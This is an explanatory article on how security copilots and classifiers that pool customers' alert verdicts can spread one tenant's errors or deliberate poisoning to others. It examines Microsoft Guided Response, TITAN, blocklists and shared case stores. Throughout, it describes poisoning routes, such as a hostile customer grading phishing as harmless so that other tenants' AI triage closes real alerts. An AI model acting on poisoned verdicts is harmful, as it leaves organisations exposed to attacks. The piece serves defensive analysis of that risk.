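# Cross-customer contamination in security AI that learns from pooled feedback

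## Verdicts, tenants and the reason vendors pool them

Many organisations buy their defence against hackers as a service. One vendor runs the product for thousands of customers, whose staff correct it as they work, for example by marking an email as harmless or a file as part of an attack. Some vendors combine these corrections and use them to improve the product for everybody. Cross-customer contamination occurs when one customer's wrong judgements change the product's output or actions for other customers. These judgements may be honest mistakes or come from an attacker who has signed up as a customer or broken into a customer's account.

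### What becomes of an alert

A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that watches an organisation's computers, accounts and email for signs of attack. The team works from alerts. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) defines an alert as a potential threat picked up by a detector, which is either a security rule or a machine-learning model. Alerts that share a piece of evidence, such as a file or internet address, form an incident.

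*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large SOC may face tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a tiny fraction are real break-ins. Much of the team's effort therefore goes into filtering alerts, ranking them, linking related ones and adding context, which *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) calls alert screening. In the first stage, triage, an analyst looks at each alert and either passes it to a more senior colleague or closes it, in which case it may never be reviewed again.

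An analyst who closes an alert usually records the reason as a verdict, a judgement that an alert, file, email or address is malicious or harmless. Verdicts usually carry one of three labels. A true positive is a real attack. A false positive is something harmless that the detector flagged as malicious. In a benign positive, the detector was right about what happened, but the activity was legitimate. Microsoft's *View and Manage security alerts* gives the example of a penetration test, in which a company pays specialists to attack its own network. Microsoft has also labelled this category "suspicious but expected".

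All three labels require an alert. The opposite error, a false negative, is something malicious that passes as harmless, and it has no label because nobody has noticed it yet. Either no detector fired, or somebody closed a real alert by mistake.

Benign positives matter most for what follows. They made up 46% of the incidents that Microsoft's customers had graded in Freitas and Gharib's data, against 35% false positives and 19% true positives. Organisations do not agree on what the label means, and 81% of the errors that the researchers' model made in one regional test confused a benign positive with one of the other two verdicts. A deeper difficulty is that a verdict can be correct at one company and wrong at another. A penetration test at company A is harmless because A ordered it, but the same activity at company B, which ordered nothing, is an attack. Microsoft accordingly advises analysts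 that they can generally ignore alerts like A's but should expect to see them again when real attackers cause them.

### Tenants and copilots

A tenant is one customer's separate account and data within a service that the vendor runs for many customers. Tenant isolation is the technical separation that keeps one tenant's data or influence from reaching the others. A service can isolate data without isolating influence. Microsoft's *Architectural approaches for AI and machine learning in multitenant solutions*, a guide for developers who build such services, notes that tenants typically cannot see each other's data but may still use the same models. A developer can train a separate model for each tenant on that tenant's data alone, train one shared model on all tenants' data, or start from a general model and tune a copy for each tenant. Training a shared model on all tenants' data is a form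 of pooling, which means combining verdicts or other feedback from several tenants into something that all of them use.

Feedback is a broader term than verdict. It covers any signal a customer gives on the product's output, including a corrected verdict, a closed case or a thumbs up.

Security copilots, which are language-model assistants or agents that help analysts investigate, sort or close alerts, have made that feedback more consequential. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, for instance, starts automatically when a relevant alert appears, such as an employee's report of a suspicious email. It closes the alert if it judges it a false alarm and leaves the incident open for a person if it judges the threat real. An analyst who disagrees can change the label, explain why in ordinary language and choose to have the agent store the explanation as a "lesson" for similar alerts, though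 so far only for alerts about email and collaboration tools. One analyst's explanation can therefore affect many later decisions, including which alerts the agent closes by itself.

### One phishing email, two companies

Suppose a criminal sends the same phishing email, with a link to a fake login page, to staff at companies A and B. Both companies use the same vendor, whose filter lets the email through. A few minutes later, somebody at A presses the "report phishing" button.

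That report is only a suspicion. According to Microsoft, more than 90% of the emails that employees report in most organisations turn out to be harmless. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes an experiment that collected reports at one large company for 15 months. Of the 7,191 reports about emails that were not part of the experiment, 3,531 concerned harmless messages and 2,371 concerned spam or unwanted newsletters. An analyst or a copilot at A therefore has to check the report. Once either confirms that the email is phishing, A has a verdict.

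In the same experiment, about 10% of the reports on a simulated phishing email arrived within five minutes of delivery and 30% to 40% within half an hour. *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020), which tracked 4.8 million visitors to phishing pages over a year, found that the average campaign took only 21 hours from its start to its last victim. If A's verdict reaches B within minutes, the vendor can pull the email from B's inboxes before most people there have opened it. Otherwise, B has to wait for one of its own employees to notice.

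B may wait in vain. Kabelet, in *Google Cloud phishing bypasses email filters*, describes a campaign in which the security company Check Point counted 9,394 phishing emails to about 3,200 organisations, or roughly three each. The emails came from genuine Google addresses, so filters trusted them. Employees in *Phishing in Organizations* reported between 8% and 22% of the simulated phishing they received, depending on how they used computers at work. At those rates, and if recipients act independently, a company that gets three copies has between a one-in-five and a one-in-two chance that anybody reports one. All the campaign's recipients together would have filed between 700 and 2,000 reports. This is a rough calculation from two unrelated sources, but it shows why a vendor that can see reports across its customers has an advantage over any single customer.

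The advantage depends on the campaign reaching both companies, and many campaigns do not spread widely. Researchers at Google and Stanford University examined 1.2 billion phishing and malware emails to Gmail users and found that most campaigns had fewer than 1,000 targets, as SecurityWeek reported in 2021. Vendors evidently still think pooling is worthwhile. By 2021 several already combined phishing reports across customers, and *Reduce time to response with classification* (Saban, 2022) describes customers' labels as feedback that Microsoft uses to improve its detections.

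### Leakage and contamination

Pooling verdicts carries A's mistakes to B as readily as its discoveries. Privacy rules do not prevent this contamination, because they address data leakage, in which A's secrets reach B: the text of an email, the name of an employee, or the fact that A was attacked. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a typical leak, in which an agent searches a memory shared by several users and returns an entry belonging to someone else. A vendor can stop that by letting each tenant search only its own entries, but may still train one model on every tenant's verdicts.

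Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response, which Freitas and Gharib built, has this structure. Its triage component is a conventional machine-learning model, not a language model, although Microsoft sells it as part of a copilot. When an analyst at B opens an incident, the software shows similar past incidents from B's own history only. However, the model that suggests a label for the incident trains every week on incidents that analysts at many organisations have graded. A sample that the researchers published from one region covers 6,100 organisations. If A's analysts give wrong grades, the model that labels B's incidents learns from them.

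The model receives each organisation's identifier as an input, so it can in principle learn that A grades oddly and confine the effect to A. Freitas and Gharib tested how well the model's labels matched the customers' own, but not how far one organisation's grades could shift another's results. So although the path from A to B is documented in a security product, its effect on B is still inferred.

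Experiments on other systems suggest that the effect can be large. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents shared by several people and built on the language model GPT-4o. In one example, a user asks a hospital database agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores that definition. A later user asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets the answer 2 instead of 0. No private information passes between the two users. Across three datasets, between 57% and 71% of later tasks came out differently because of what an earlier user had told the agent in good faith. The researchers wrote the 34 local conventions by hand to clash with later tasks, so the figures measure how often a clash changes the result, not how often clashes arise.

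Cleaning the shared memory helped more in some settings than in others. Yang and colleagues had a language model strip local conventions from each record before storing it. In a simulated office chat, the rate fell from 57% to 6%. In one of the hospital databases, it fell only from 60% to 41%, because the stored records included program code that still contained the convention. Labels don't reliably prevent the problem either. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) reports that agents sometimes wrote code to another person's naming convention even when the instructions marked every stored preference with the user it came from and gave the current user's own preferences priority. By analogy, a verdict from A could still mislead B's copilot whether the vendor removes A's name from it or attaches A's name to it.

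The users in these experiments meant no harm. In poisoning, someone deliberately supplies false data so that a system learns the wrong thing. A dishonest customer would use the same channel as a careless one, but could choose which errors to send.

### What a poisoner could want

One aim of an attacker is a false negative, in which the shared system passes something malicious. Suppose the criminal in the phishing example controls an account at A. Before the main campaign begins, the account's supposed analysts mark emails of the same design as harmless. If the vendor's system learns from those verdicts, B's copilot may close its employees' reports as false alarms. Nobody at B then investigates, even though the employees followed their training. *Sunrise to Sunset* found that at least 7.42% of the people who reached a phishing page entered their login details, so B would likely have stolen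 passwords and no open alert.

Such a failure would be hard to tell from an ordinary one, since triage tools also miss real attacks when nobody has interfered with them. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising a language-model agent on 1,247 alerts from a recorded network attack, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Their own design, in which separate agents challenge and judge every proposed decision, missed 3.1% but sent more alerts to human analysts. Nearly all the attack alerts came from an intruder scanning websites for weaknesses, so these rates may not apply to phishing. In a test of the model behind Copilot Guided Response, it mislabelled 220 of 1,149 real attacks, or 19%, as harmless or expected. Freitas and Gharib report this error rate as 2.4%, but that is a share of all incidents in the test, not just the real attacks. The deployed product withholds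 suggestions when the model's confidence is too low, so customers should see fewer of these mistakes.

The poisoner's other aim is to cause a false positive that spreads, so that the shared system blocks something harmless. The poisoner marks a legitimate program, website or sender as malicious, perhaps to damage the firm behind it or to make customers lose patience with the security product. The harm depends on what the product may do without human approval. Blocking a newsletter is a nuisance, but Copilot Guided Response can recommend that an analyst contain a user's account, isolate a machine from the network or stop a virtual server. Freitas and Gharib warn that fully automatic systems need very high confidence, for example 99%, to avoid disabling critical equipment by mistake. If a hospital let such a system act without approval, a false verdict on its booking software could take the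 booking server offline.

The second kind of attack is easier to notice because people complain when their tools stop working, and a vendor that hears the same complaint from many customers can reverse the change. When a copilot wrongly closes an alert without telling the customer that anything was wrong, the customer doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

There is little direct evidence on whether a hostile customer could achieve either aim against a security copilot. Vendors' manuals and research papers describe what some products collect and how they learn from it, but usually not how much weight one customer carries. The best-documented incidents involve older security services, especially antivirus products that relied on one another's verdicts. Most of the measurements come from systems even less like a security copilot, namely chatbots that learn from users' ratings, recommender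 systems, and models that many parties train jointly. How well those results transfer depends on whether a security vendor's pipeline has the weakness that each experiment exploited.

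## How one customer's verdict reaches other customers

A verdict from company A can reach company B by at least five routes, and one product may use several of them. The routes differ in what the vendor stores, how soon the verdict affects B, and whether anyone checks it before then.

| Route | What goes in | What the vendor stores | What other tenants get | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared blocklist | A sender, link or file that A has confirmed as malicious | An entry on a common list | Automatic blocking of anything that matches | Up to a day in one product |
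| Shared classifier | A's grades on closed alerts or emails | Labelled training examples | Suggested verdicts from a retrained model | Until the next training run, weekly in Microsoft's case |
| Shared language model | Ratings, with the questions and answers they refer to | Training examples | Different answers from the tuned model | Until the next version |
| Shared case store | A closed case and its verdict | The case itself, ready for lookup | The old verdict as evidence about a new alert | Almost none |
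| Vendor staff | Submissions, complaints and disputes | A changed rule, filter or threshold | Changed detections | As long as the review takes |

### Shared blocklists

A blocklist is a list of senders, web links and files that a mail server should stop. KnowBe4, which sells software for handling reported emails, compiles a Global Blocklist from its customers' own blocklists and other sources. Each entry holds one sender, one link or one file hash, a short code that identifies a file by its contents. If a customer subscribes, its mail server quarantines any email with a matching link or file and sends email from a matching sender to the junk folder. New entries can take up to 24 hours to reach the server, which is slow for phishing because the average campaign in *Sunrise to Sunset* lasted 21 hours.

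Only malicious verdicts become entries, so a mistake on this route causes false positives. Such a mistake is fairly easy to find and undo, because B can see every entry and set its own server to ignore any of them. Before an entry joins the list, an employee reports the email, the customer's security team confirms the report, and KnowBe4's researchers examine it. A hostile customer would control the report and the confirmation, but would still have to fool the researchers.

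### Shared classifiers

The vendor keeps each graded alert or email as a training example and periodically uses the whole collection to train a new classifier, a model that sorts things into categories such as malicious and harmless. eWeek's *Ironscales Launches Themis AI Assistant to Improve Email Security* describes an early case in which an email security company analysed four years of verdicts by analysts at companies in many sectors.

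A wrong label can do more damage than a wrong blocklist entry because a model generalises. If customer A wrongly grades one kind of alert as harmless, the model may rate similar alerts at customer B as harmless, including kinds that no customer has graded. A label that wrongly marks an alert as malicious can spread in the same way. Wrong labels are also harder to undo. A vendor can delete a blocklist entry in seconds, but to remove a label's effect from a trained model, it must first identify the wrong label and then usually retrain without it.

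Some vendors give some labels more weight than others. Bassill writes that EmilyAI, an automated SOC analyst his firm runs, weights each closed case by the role of the analyst who closed it, how long the analyst took to close it and the depth of the notes. This should discount hurried work, but it would do less against a dishonest customer, because the role and the notes come from the customer's own case records.

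### Shared language models

Vendors can also tune a language model on users' ratings. They usually collect answers that users approved or rejected, then adjust the model to make answers like the approved ones more likely. The adjustment affects every tenant that uses the tuned model, including tenants that never rated anything.

This route is plausible, but it is the least documented one in security products. Microsoft invites analysts to rate each recommendation in Guided Response and says that feedback improves future responses. Customers can also let Microsoft capture their Copilot data for human review and for developing security-specific models. Neither statement establishes that a thumbs up becomes a training label. Bassill, who sells a competing product, wrote in 2025 that most security products built on language models did not feed customers' feedback into training.

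### Shared case stores

A product can also look up old cases that resemble a new alert and show them to an analyst or a copilot. This needs no training, so a wrong verdict can take effect on the next similar alert. Ironscales' *Evolution of Email Incident Response* describes a tool that checks each suspicious email against earlier verdicts by other customers' analysts and predicts what a human analyst would decide. If its confidence is high enough and the customer's policy allows it, the tool acts without human approval.

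The risk of contamination depends a good deal on who adds verdicts to the shared store. Arctic Wolf's *Detecting Identity Attacks at Scale with Herd Immunity* describes a service that compares an unusual sign-in with confirmed break-ins at other customers. The vendor's own investigators and systems confirm those break-ins, so a customer cannot add a false one just by closing an alert. The service also checks whether the same internet address has signed in by the same method at unrelated customers during the past seven days. This check uses pooled activity and needs no verdicts. In April 2026, one address signed in to nearly 150 accounts at more than 110 customers within a week, which would have given the check ample data.

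Security agents may rely heavily on old verdicts. For example, the software company Elastic runs language-model agents in its own SOC that read how analysts closed alerts from the same detection rule over the previous 30 days. Elastic instructs the agents to treat the analyst's choice as the truth. After Elastic added these cases and other background information, the agents' verdicts matched the analysts' in 92% of cases, up from 60%. The company calls this accuracy, but the figure would also rise if the agents learned to repeat the analysts' mistakes. All the cases came from Elastic, so no other company was at risk. If several tenants shared a store of cases, the same instruction would lead one tenant's agent to treat another tenant's verdict as the truth.

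### Vendor staff

Customers who think Microsoft's email filter has misjudged a message can submit it for review. According to Microsoft's *Submission result definitions in Exchange Online Protection and Defender for Office 365*, the company checks whether the customer's own settings overrode the filter, examines the links and attachments, and has human graders review the message. If the review finds the message clean or malicious, Microsoft may update its filters. Customers' security teams have also been able to dispute the result since August 2025, a change Microsoft (2025) announced that July. In November, Microsoft (2025) added an AI grading system for phishing submissions alongside its existing models and human reviewers.

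Both "harmless" and "malicious" verdicts can spread this way, but the customer's opinion only prompts a review, so an error reaches B only if Microsoft makes the same mistake as A. That protection is strongest when the evidence is in the message itself. A reviewer can open a link and find a fake login page, but can't easily confirm that A really ordered a penetration test. The protection disappears if an engineer works from totals without reviewing individual cases, for instance by making a rule less sensitive after many customers have graded its alerts as false positives.

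### Feedback that stays with one tenant

Some products store an analyst's correction where only that customer's copilot can use it. In Microsoft's example, an analyst tells the phishing triage agent that emails from hrtools.com come from their company's training supplier, so it shouldn't flag them unless a link leads to malware. The agent keeps this in its memory and applies it in later runs.

Microsoft recognises that someone could poison this memory, deliberately or by mistake. The customer's administrator decides who may give the agent feedback and can read, edit or delete what it has stored. A false instruction could still make the agent dismiss real attacks at A, but it cannot reach B through this memory. The memory suits facts that hold at only one company, such as the name of a training supplier. The drawback is that B gains nothing if A's correction reveals a new attack.

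Isolating each customer's memory protects only what is stored in that memory. An analyst's grade on the same incident may still enter a shared training set, as happens in the best-documented product of this kind.

### Copilot Guided Response, step by step

The 2024 paper on Copilot Guided Response by Freitas and Gharib describes the training process in enough detail to infer whether each step would limit one tenant's influence. These inferences are untested, and the deployed product may have safeguards that the paper leaves out.

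Microsoft runs a separate copy of the system in each region to comply with privacy rules, and each copy trains new models every week on its own region's data. A's grades therefore cannot affect B through these models if the two companies are in different regions. Regional separation is the design's firmest limit on how far a grade's effects can spread, but it also makes some pools small. The number of graded incidents ranged from 8,900 to 139,000 across 12 sampled regions, so 500 wrong grades would be 0.4% of the largest pool but almost 6% of the smallest.

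Each alert in the training data comes with an organisation identifier, the detector that fired, the product, category and severity, and 67 columns of numerical measurements. Freitas and Gharib included the identifier partly so that the models could learn each SOC's habits, which might keep A's odd grading from affecting other customers.

Two later steps make that harder. A region can have up to 50,000 organisations and more than 100,000 detectors, too many for the software to handle as separate columns, so the system gives every organisation with fewer than 10 alerts the same generic value. The model can no longer tell these organisations apart, so it cannot confine one's strange grading to that organisation. Each should do little damage, since it has at most nine incidents to grade.

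The system then uses principal component analysis to compress tens of thousands of columns into about 40 combinations of columns that preserve 95% of the variation in the data. A small organisation's identity column is zero in almost every row, so it contributes very little variation, and much of that is probably in the 5% that the system discards. If so, the model learns from A's grades without a clear indication that they came from A. The paper does not report how much information about an organisation's identity remains after compression.

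Before training, the system groups incidents that involve the same combination of detectors and keeps at most 1,000 incidents, chosen at random, for each combination and grade. Freitas and Gharib introduced this limit to stop the computers from running out of memory. It applies to all tenants together, so it is not an influence cap, which would limit how far one tenant can move a shared result. If A had graded most of the incidents in a group, A could account for most of the incidents kept.

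The limit can even strengthen a minority view. Suppose other customers have graded 5,000 incidents of one kind as real attacks, and customer A has graded 1,000 of the same kind as benign. A's share of the labels rises from one-sixth to half when the system cuts each grade to 1,000 labels.

The model is a random forest, a set of decision trees that each classify an incident through a series of yes-or-no questions and then vote. The system tries forests of 100 to 400 trees and keeps the settings that perform best on a separate validation set. Each tree normally learns from a different random sample of incidents, so the vote smooths out scattered errors. It doesn't smooth out one customer's consistent error in the same way, because that error appears in roughly the same proportion in every sample. The error's effect should depend on how many other customers grade the same kind of incident. For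 a common alert, thousands of other grades would outweigh customer A's. For a rare one, A's grades could be most of the evidence, and the trees may keep dividing incidents into smaller groups until each contains only a handful.

The system sets aside a random 20% of the graded incidents for testing. It then compares the new model with previous ones and accepts it if its macro-F1 score is within a few percentage points of theirs. Macro-F1 combines two error rates for each grade and averages the result over the three grades, with 1 being a perfect score.

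This comparison should catch a model that has broadly failed but could miss a narrow change. In one region's test of 9,160 incidents, the published model scored about 0.91. If a new model mislabelled another 50 real attacks as benign, the score would fall only to about 0.90. Freitas and Gharib have good reason to tolerate such dips, because customers keep adding new detectors and products.

A deeper weakness of the test is that its grades come from the same customers as the training grades, so a false verdict from A can end up in either the training data or the test data. If A mislabels an entire type of incident, a model that learns A's error scores higher because it matches A's test grades. One remedy is to test on cases whose answers the vendor has established independently. Bassill describes periodic tests of this sort for EmilyAI, but the published description of the Guided Response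 process includes none for its triage model.

Analysts see a suggested grade only when the model's confidence clears a threshold, set so that 90% of suggestions should be right, meaning that they match a customer's grade. At that threshold, the system makes suggestions for 41% of incidents. The threshold could keep some contamination from reaching customer B. If customer A's grades conflict with other customers' grades, the model's trees may split their votes, and B gets no suggestion instead of a wrong one. But where A supplies most of the evidence, the model could be both confident and wrong.

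### What the published results cover

Without the confidence threshold, the triage models had an average precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.86 across the 12 regions. Precision is the share of a model's labels that match the customers' own, and recall is the share of the customers' labels that the model reproduces. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.84 to 0.91. Users who confirmed or dismissed the deployed product's recommendations responded positively 89% of the time.

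None of these figures measures one customer's influence, but outside researchers could study it using a similar model. The published sample of 6,100 organisations, called GUIDE, covers one million graded incidents over two weeks, with 1.6 million alerts and more than 13 million pieces of evidence. Each organisation's name is replaced with a random identifier. A researcher could change one organisation's grades, retrain the model and count how many labels change at the others. GUIDE has about 160 graded incidents per organisation on average, but Freitas and Gharib note that SOCs differ greatly in how often they grade, so some would influence the model far more than others.

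A second shared model produces Guided Response's containment recommendations, learning from the actions customers took on earlier alerts. The limit of 1,000 does not apply to this model, because alerts need less memory than incidents. In the sampled regions with any such data, the number of labelled alerts ranged from 270 to 180,000. In a region with only 270, a single busy customer could supply a large share.

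According to Microsoft's current documentation, the product's third function, the search for similar incidents, still stays within one organisation. But the shared model may affect the results. The search first looks for B's past incidents that involved the same detectors and received the same recommended grade, and includes other grades only if it finds fewer than five. If the shared model wrongly recommends "benign", the analyst may therefore first see past incidents that also received a benign recommendation. These would look like independent support for the suggestion, even though the search used the same model's recommendations to select them.

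### What Microsoft has added since 2024

In June 2025 Microsoft connected Guided Response to TITAN, a system that estimates how likely an internet address, file or email is to be malicious. *Introducing TITAN-Powered Recommendations in Security Copilot Guided Response* (AmitZeevi, 2025) lists customer feedback among TITAN's sources and explains that a malicious address found at one customer helps protect others. If an incident at B involves an item that TITAN has flagged, Guided Response recommends how to grade the incident and what to contain. This gave A's grades a second way into Guided Response.

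It is also a faster way. Freitas and Gharib (2024), in *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, describe a network of organisations, incidents, alerts and items of evidence that the software updates every hour. Each item gets a score between 0, for harmless, and 1, for malicious. For items seen at several organisations, the starting score can draw on the following counts, among others:

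- how many organisations have identified the item as a true positive
- how many organisations have seen it
- how many alerts about it customers have graded as true positives
- how many alerts about it customers have graded as false or benign positives

How much one tenant can affect a score depends on what the system counts. Tenant A adds only one to a count of organisations, however many alerts it grades, but it can add many to a count of graded alerts. Microsoft does not disclose how much weight each count has, so the published design doesn't settle whether A could move a score much by itself.

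TITAN then spreads scores to items about which it knows little. It gives each unknown item the average of its neighbours' scores, weighted by the strength of the links between them:

new score = sum of (link strength × neighbour's score) ÷ sum of link strengths

It repeats this until the scores settle. Items that began at 0.9 or above, or at 0.1 or below, keep their original scores. If a range of internet addresses has equally strong links to three known addresses, two scored 1 and one scored 0, the range gets a score of about 0.67, before a final adjustment that makes the scores usable as probabilities. A verdict about one address can therefore change the score of a neighbour that nobody has judged.

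Some settings would limit how far a mistake spreads. In the published version, the link between an organisation and its incidents is a tenth as strong as the link between an incident and its alerts, so suspicion spreads weakly between incidents that share only an organisation. Links also expire, after six hours for a group of similar emails and seven days for a file, so a wrong score should fade unless new evidence renews it. The values in use are confidential, and the published ones do not limit an organisation's total contribution.

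TITAN also supports automatic disruption, in which Microsoft's product stops an attack by, for example, disabling a user's account. Freitas and Gharib report that TITAN raised the share of incidents that the product disrupts by 21%, and that these actions were 99% precise, according to customer feedback and expert review. A shared score can therefore contribute to action at B before anyone there has looked at the incident. Alerts that the product disrupts automatically then enter the network with a score of 1. An early mistake could lend support to later ones until its links expire, though Freitas and Gharib report no such case.

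Microsoft's newer tools seem to rely less directly on customers' grades. *Introducing AI-powered incident prioritization in Microsoft Defender* (agharib, 2026) describes a score that ranks incidents by urgency. The listed inputs include severity, the importance of the affected equipment and the rarity of the alert, but not customers' grades. Another input, "signal-to-noise characteristics", could depend on grades indirectly if Microsoft uses those grades to judge how often a detector is right.

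Microsoft has also added an agent that searches existing incidents for malicious activity that no alert has caught. In *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, Freitas and Gharib (2026) explain that the agent uses TITAN's scores as supporting evidence and never as verdicts on their own. They leave triage to other Copilot systems and cite the Guided Response paper for it. This suggests the older design is still in use, although details such as the weekly schedule or the limit of 1,000 may have changed.

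According to the same paper, the agent runs at tens of thousands of organisations, but only 208 of them graded any of its alerts over 120 days in 12 regions, giving 1,088 grades in all. The ten most active organisations supplied 23% of the grades, nearly five times an equal share. Freitas and Gharib conclude that no small group of customers dominated their evaluation, which is fair when measuring average quality. They used the grades to assess the agent and list learning from customers' feedback as future work. If Microsoft trains on such grades, a customer that grades a few dozen alerts could be one of the largest contributors to the pool.

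## What vendors disclose about pooling, isolation and weighting

Guided Response is unusual because its designers published a paper on how it learns. For most security products, a customer who wants to know whether other companies' verdicts affect its alerts must rely on manuals, privacy pages and advertising. These contain the vendor's claims, which may differ from what the product does. A customer can still learn from them who supplies the verdicts, whether the verdicts affect other tenants, whether new customers share by default, how to stop sharing, and whether the vendor describes any weighting of contributors or defence against poisoning.

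### Who supplies the verdicts

Ironscales describes the most direct path from one customer's feedback to all its other customers. *Crowdsourced Threat Intelligence* advertises a network of 20,000 security administrators at customer companies. Ironscales claims that as soon as one of them confirms a new phishing attack, it shields every mailbox it protects from similar emails and updates its machine-learning models to catch variations. In a post from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, the company said that Themis, its automated analyst that learns from customers' verdicts, was 93% accurate.

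If the advertisement is literally true, one false confirmation blocks harmless email at every customer. The real product may well require a second confirmation that the advertisement doesn't mention. As with a blocklist, the main risk is false positives, because the advertisement covers only emails that somebody confirms as phishing. A "harmless" verdict may reach other customers more slowly or not at all.

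KnowBe4 also starts from customers' verdicts, but its researchers check each threat before it joins the Global Blocklist. The trade publication MSSP Alert describes a companion feature, Global PhishRIP, which quarantines confirmed phishing emails that some customers have reported in other customers' mailboxes before anyone there notices them. A mistake could therefore remove delivered email as well as block new messages.

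CrowdStrike takes its labels from its own analysts in Falcon Complete, a managed service that investigates alerts on customers' behalf. CrowdStrike reports that every decision these analysts make to sort, escalate or clean up after an alert helps train the models behind Charlotte AI, its security copilot. The analysts also record their reasons and score Charlotte's decisions during real attacks. Customer usage may also contribute, since CrowdStrike described the models on its *Charlotte AI* page in April 2025 as tuned with expert context and "anonymized usage", which could mean customers' ratings or only counts of which features they use.

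SentinelOne seems to use both sources. Its copilot, Purple AI, has a feature called Community Verdict that indicates which alerts to deal with first. According to the *Purple AI* product page, SentinelOne trained the feature on investigations by its managed service, and the "global analyst community", which probably includes customers, continuously refines it. In 2024, Techzine's *SentinelOne promotes Purple AI from security assistant to autonomous SOC analyst* described a related score that compares an alert with results at other customers worldwide. A high score means those customers also treated such alerts as dangerous.

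Some claims are too vague to classify. IBM's *AI-enhanced triage and detection* advertises algorithms, "honed globally across all our customers", that automatically close and escalate alerts. IBM could have trained those algorithms on customers' verdicts, or its engineers could have adjusted them by hand as they saw more cases. Only training on verdicts would let a customer influence the algorithms just by closing its own alerts.

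The table compares the products whose vendors give more detail. "Not described" means that the public product pages do not cover the point, but a contract or a private briefing could.

| Product | Who supplies the verdicts | Effect on other tenants | Default | How a customer can stop | Weighting or defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Security Copilot | Users who rate answers or share their sessions | Possible, through security-specific models | Sharing off when Microsoft sets up the product automatically; on in older instructions | Two switches for data, a support ticket for ratings | Human review of shared data; no weighting described |
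| Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent | The customer's authorised analysts | None described | Nothing stored until an analyst saves a lesson | Reject the lesson or remove the agent | Permissions, checks for relevance and conflict |
| CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI | CrowdStrike's analysts | Yes, through shared models | Not described | Not described | Expert labels and regular scoring |
| SentinelOne's Community Verdict | SentinelOne's investigators and an "analyst community" | Yes | Not described | Not described | No weighting described |
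| Ironscales | Customers' administrators | Yes, immediately | Apparently on for every mailbox | Not described | Not described |
| KnowBe4's Global Blocklist | Customers, then KnowBe4's researchers | Yes, if they subscribe | Receiving is off until the customer enables it | Unsubscribe or ignore single entries | Staff review every entry |
| EmilyAI | Tenants that have consented | Yes, once enough tenants have seen a pattern | Off until the tenant consents | Withhold consent | Minimum number of tenants, waiting period |
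| Intezer's Org Brain | One customer's analysts and past cases | None described | Not applicable | Override what the system has learned | Consistency checks |
| Elastic's own SOC | Elastic's analysts | None, as only Elastic uses it | Not applicable | Not applicable | No weighting; the analyst's verdict counts as the truth |

### The vendor's analysts or the customer's

If only CrowdStrike's employees label the data, a criminal who signs up as a customer can't teach Charlotte that an attack is harmless by closing alerts about it. Arctic Wolf's reliance on its own investigators, described earlier, gives similar protection. A vendor can also train its own staff to label consistently, which matters because organisations disagree so much about what counts as a benign positive.

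A hostile customer can still try to deceive the vendor's analysts, who see the customer's network mainly through data from the customer's own computers and need the customer's word for some alerts. For example, an analyst who sees what looks like a penetration test has to ask whether the company ordered it. If the customer falsely says yes, that answer could enter the training data as an expert's judgment. This attack takes more effort than marking a thousand alerts "benign", and the analyst may notice that the story doesn't fit the evidence. It would suit a patient attacker who wants to change how the AI treats one particular technique.

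Relying on staff has other drawbacks. Customers' verdicts are plentiful and cost the vendor nothing, while a managed service must pay its analysts and covers only the customers that buy it. Staff errors may also be less varied. Thousands of separate SOCs make different mistakes, some of which cancel out when a vendor pools their verdicts, but a bad habit shared by one team of experts affects every label it produces.

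The experts may also become less independent of the model as they use it more. CrowdStrike's analysts use its agents to investigate live attacks, and the analysts' decisions then train the agents. If analysts see Charlotte's answer before giving their own, they may accept some wrong answers they would not have reached alone. CrowdStrike reports 98% triage accuracy for Charlotte, but this figure measures how often its decisions match those of the Falcon Complete team, so it would not reveal errors that the team and the model share.

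On balance, vendor-employed analysts seem the safer source of labels against a hostile customer, because they remove the easiest form of poisoning. They don't protect against the vendor's own mistakes.

### Microsoft's sharing settings

Microsoft has published more about data sharing than the other vendors in the table, and the details have changed over time. Two Security Copilot settings let Microsoft capture customers' data, including the questions staff ask, the information the copilot retrieves and the answers it gives. One lets human reviewers check how well the product works, and the other lets Microsoft use the data to build and test what it calls its security AI model.

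The model-building setting is the clearer route for errors to pass from customer A to customer B. Microsoft promises not to share the data with OpenAI or use it to train the foundation models, the large general-purpose language models that Security Copilot runs on. But according to its settings guide, Microsoft does use the data to develop security-specific models built on top of a foundation model, for use in Copilot and other products. If A's errors enter one of those models, they could affect B even though the foundation model is unchanged.

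Microsoft states in its current product description that the language models behind Security Copilot "aren't trained on Security Copilot Customer Data". It says they get security knowledge from connected tools and documents that the software looks up for each question. The statement about training refers to the Azure OpenAI models, so it does not rule out a separate security-specific model trained on shared data. In its descriptions, Microsoft does not say whether such a model answers customers' questions today or, if one does, how many customers contribute to it.

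The default depends on how a customer got the product. An older privacy page, from when the product was called Copilot for Security, states that sharing is on by default but also refers to customers who "opt in". This wording may reflect a setup process in which an administrator sees both options already selected and can clear them. In November 2025 Microsoft began to include Security Copilot in Microsoft 365 E5, a premium business subscription, and scheduled automatic activation for eligible customers from January 2026. Microsoft sets both options to off for these customers. A customer that set up the product earlier should check its settings, because Microsoft may not have switched sharing off for existing users.

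Leaving sharing off by default is good for privacy, but it could make poisoning easier. Most administrators leave default settings alone, so fewer honest customers may contribute, while a poisoner would switch sharing on. One hostile customer among 1,000 equal contributors supplies 0.1% of the data, but among 50 it supplies 2%. Microsoft publishes no such numbers, and its reviewers may reject bad data. This side effect is possible, but nobody has documented it.

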